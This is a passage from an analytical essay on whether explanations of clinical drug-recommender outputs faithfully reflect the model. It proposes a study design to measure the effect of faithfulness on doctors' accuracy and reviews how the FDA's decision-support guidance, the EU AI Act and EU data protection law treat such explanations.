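None of these experiments compared a faithful explanation with an equally convincing unfaithful one. An experiment could not measure the effect of faithfulness just by showing every doctor the sentence "recommended because of diabetic nephropathy" and telling half of them that it explains model 1's recommendation and half that it explains model 2's. The sentence would be faithful only to model 2, but both groups would see the same patient, drug and reason, so they would make the same decisions.

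An explanation's faithfulness can matter when doctors use what they read about one patient to judge the model's advice for another. A useful experiment would therefore need a series of patients and a real model that the researchers had tested by deleting and changing facts in the records to see how its recommendations changed. One group of doctors would read explanations that matched the test results, and another would read medical reasons chosen without reference to the model. The researchers would match the two sets for length and for plausibility, as rated beforehand by independent doctors.

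The last patients in the series should include some for whom the model's habits lead it astray, such as a man who has seen a cardiologist but has no reason to take lisinopril. For right and wrong recommendations separately, the researchers could then calculate

effect of faithfulness = accuracy with faithful explanations − accuracy with unfaithful ones

They could also ask doctors to predict the model's output for an altered record, which would test the kind of understanding that Hatherley and colleagues value.

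Matching explanations for plausibility removes those that are faithful but strange. These may be the most useful ones, since a doctor who reads that a skull fracture raised a patient's predicted kidney risk is warned that the prediction may be unreliable. The study would need a third group that saw faithful explanations exactly as the method produced them.

The study would also have to be large. If the true difference between two explanation types were 0.065, the difference Jacobs and colleagues observed for wrong recommendations, the study would need more than twice as many responses as theirs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing each doctor several wrong recommendations would be a cheaper way to collect those responses than recruiting 500 doctors.

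### The US exemption for decision-support software

US law doesn't require every clinical recommender to explain its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance follows a 2022 interpretation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Hospitals may still use software that falls outside the exclusion, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

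To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support health professionals' decisions rather than direct them. Its developers must also intend it to let professionals "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

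For that last criterion, the FDA recommends identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm, and showing relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. It also recommends naming the sources behind the advice, such as a guideline with its date or version. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion even with a good explanation, because the agency thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the explanation.

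A separate medical justification, such as a sound chain of axioms about ACE inhibitors, might be enough if "basis" means the evidence that supports the recommendation. But "basis" could also mean what the software used to reach the recommendation, and the FDA's examples mostly support this second reading.

In one example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The agency says the software fails the criterion because of three gaps taken together: it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, it gives too few details about the training and validation data, and it provides nothing to help professionals understand the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". Correct statements about breast cancer would not fill any of these gaps. By the same reasoning, a chain linking lisinopril to nephropathy would not be enough for a learned recommender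 that relied on old prescriptions.

One example that passes is software that lists treatments for kidney failure by applying practice guidelines. It shows how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria and whether any expected data are missing. Here the medical justification is also the basis of the recommendation, as it would be for a recommender that computed its advice from a knowledge base and reported each step.

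The FDA accepts alternative approaches, and it doesn't say whether an algorithm that disclosed its inputs and validation data, but not the key variables for each patient, would meet this criterion. Its recommendations for the criterion include no test of whether the variables shown are the ones that mattered to the algorithm's output. The FDA mentions usability testing, but the studies of clinicians show that people can find an unfaithful explanation useful.

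The criterion also assumes that professionals won't rely too heavily on advice if they can review the basis for it. The FDA itself warns about automation bias, and the antidepressant experiment gives little reason to think that an explanation alone prevents it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to risk, and software that counts as a medical device will often be high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying the rules for high-risk systems were in force by 29 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* lists medical devices among those products, so the later date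 applies to most drug recommenders that the Act covers.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include information relevant to explaining the output, but only where applicable. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system.

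These provisions don't mention faithfulness, and they don't clearly require a reason for each recommendation, but a medical justification alone would be a weak way to meet them. To interpret a score of 0.85 for lisinopril, a doctor needs to know whether it estimates the chance that the drug will help or the chance that another doctor would prescribe it. She can't learn this from the statement that ACE inhibitors lower pressure in the kidneys' filters, and she could misinterpret the score if she took that statement for the model's reasoning.

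Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. A medical justification could properly be one of those elements. If the doctor prescribed lisinopril because it protects the man's kidneys, that is a true account of her decision, whatever the model computed. But it would not explain the system's role. To do that, the hospital would have to say at least that a model suggested the drug and how much weight the doctor gave the suggestion.

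However, Article 86 covers only systems on the Act's list of stand-alone uses. That list includes triage of emergency patients but not drug recommendation as such, so this right does not apply to a recommender that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The EU's data protection law separately lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Panigutti and colleagues note that scholars dispute whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The wording refers to the system's logic, which an explanation produced without using the model doesn't describe. But the requirement applies to automated decisions, and a doctor who genuinely weighs a recommendation before prescribing has made the decision herself.
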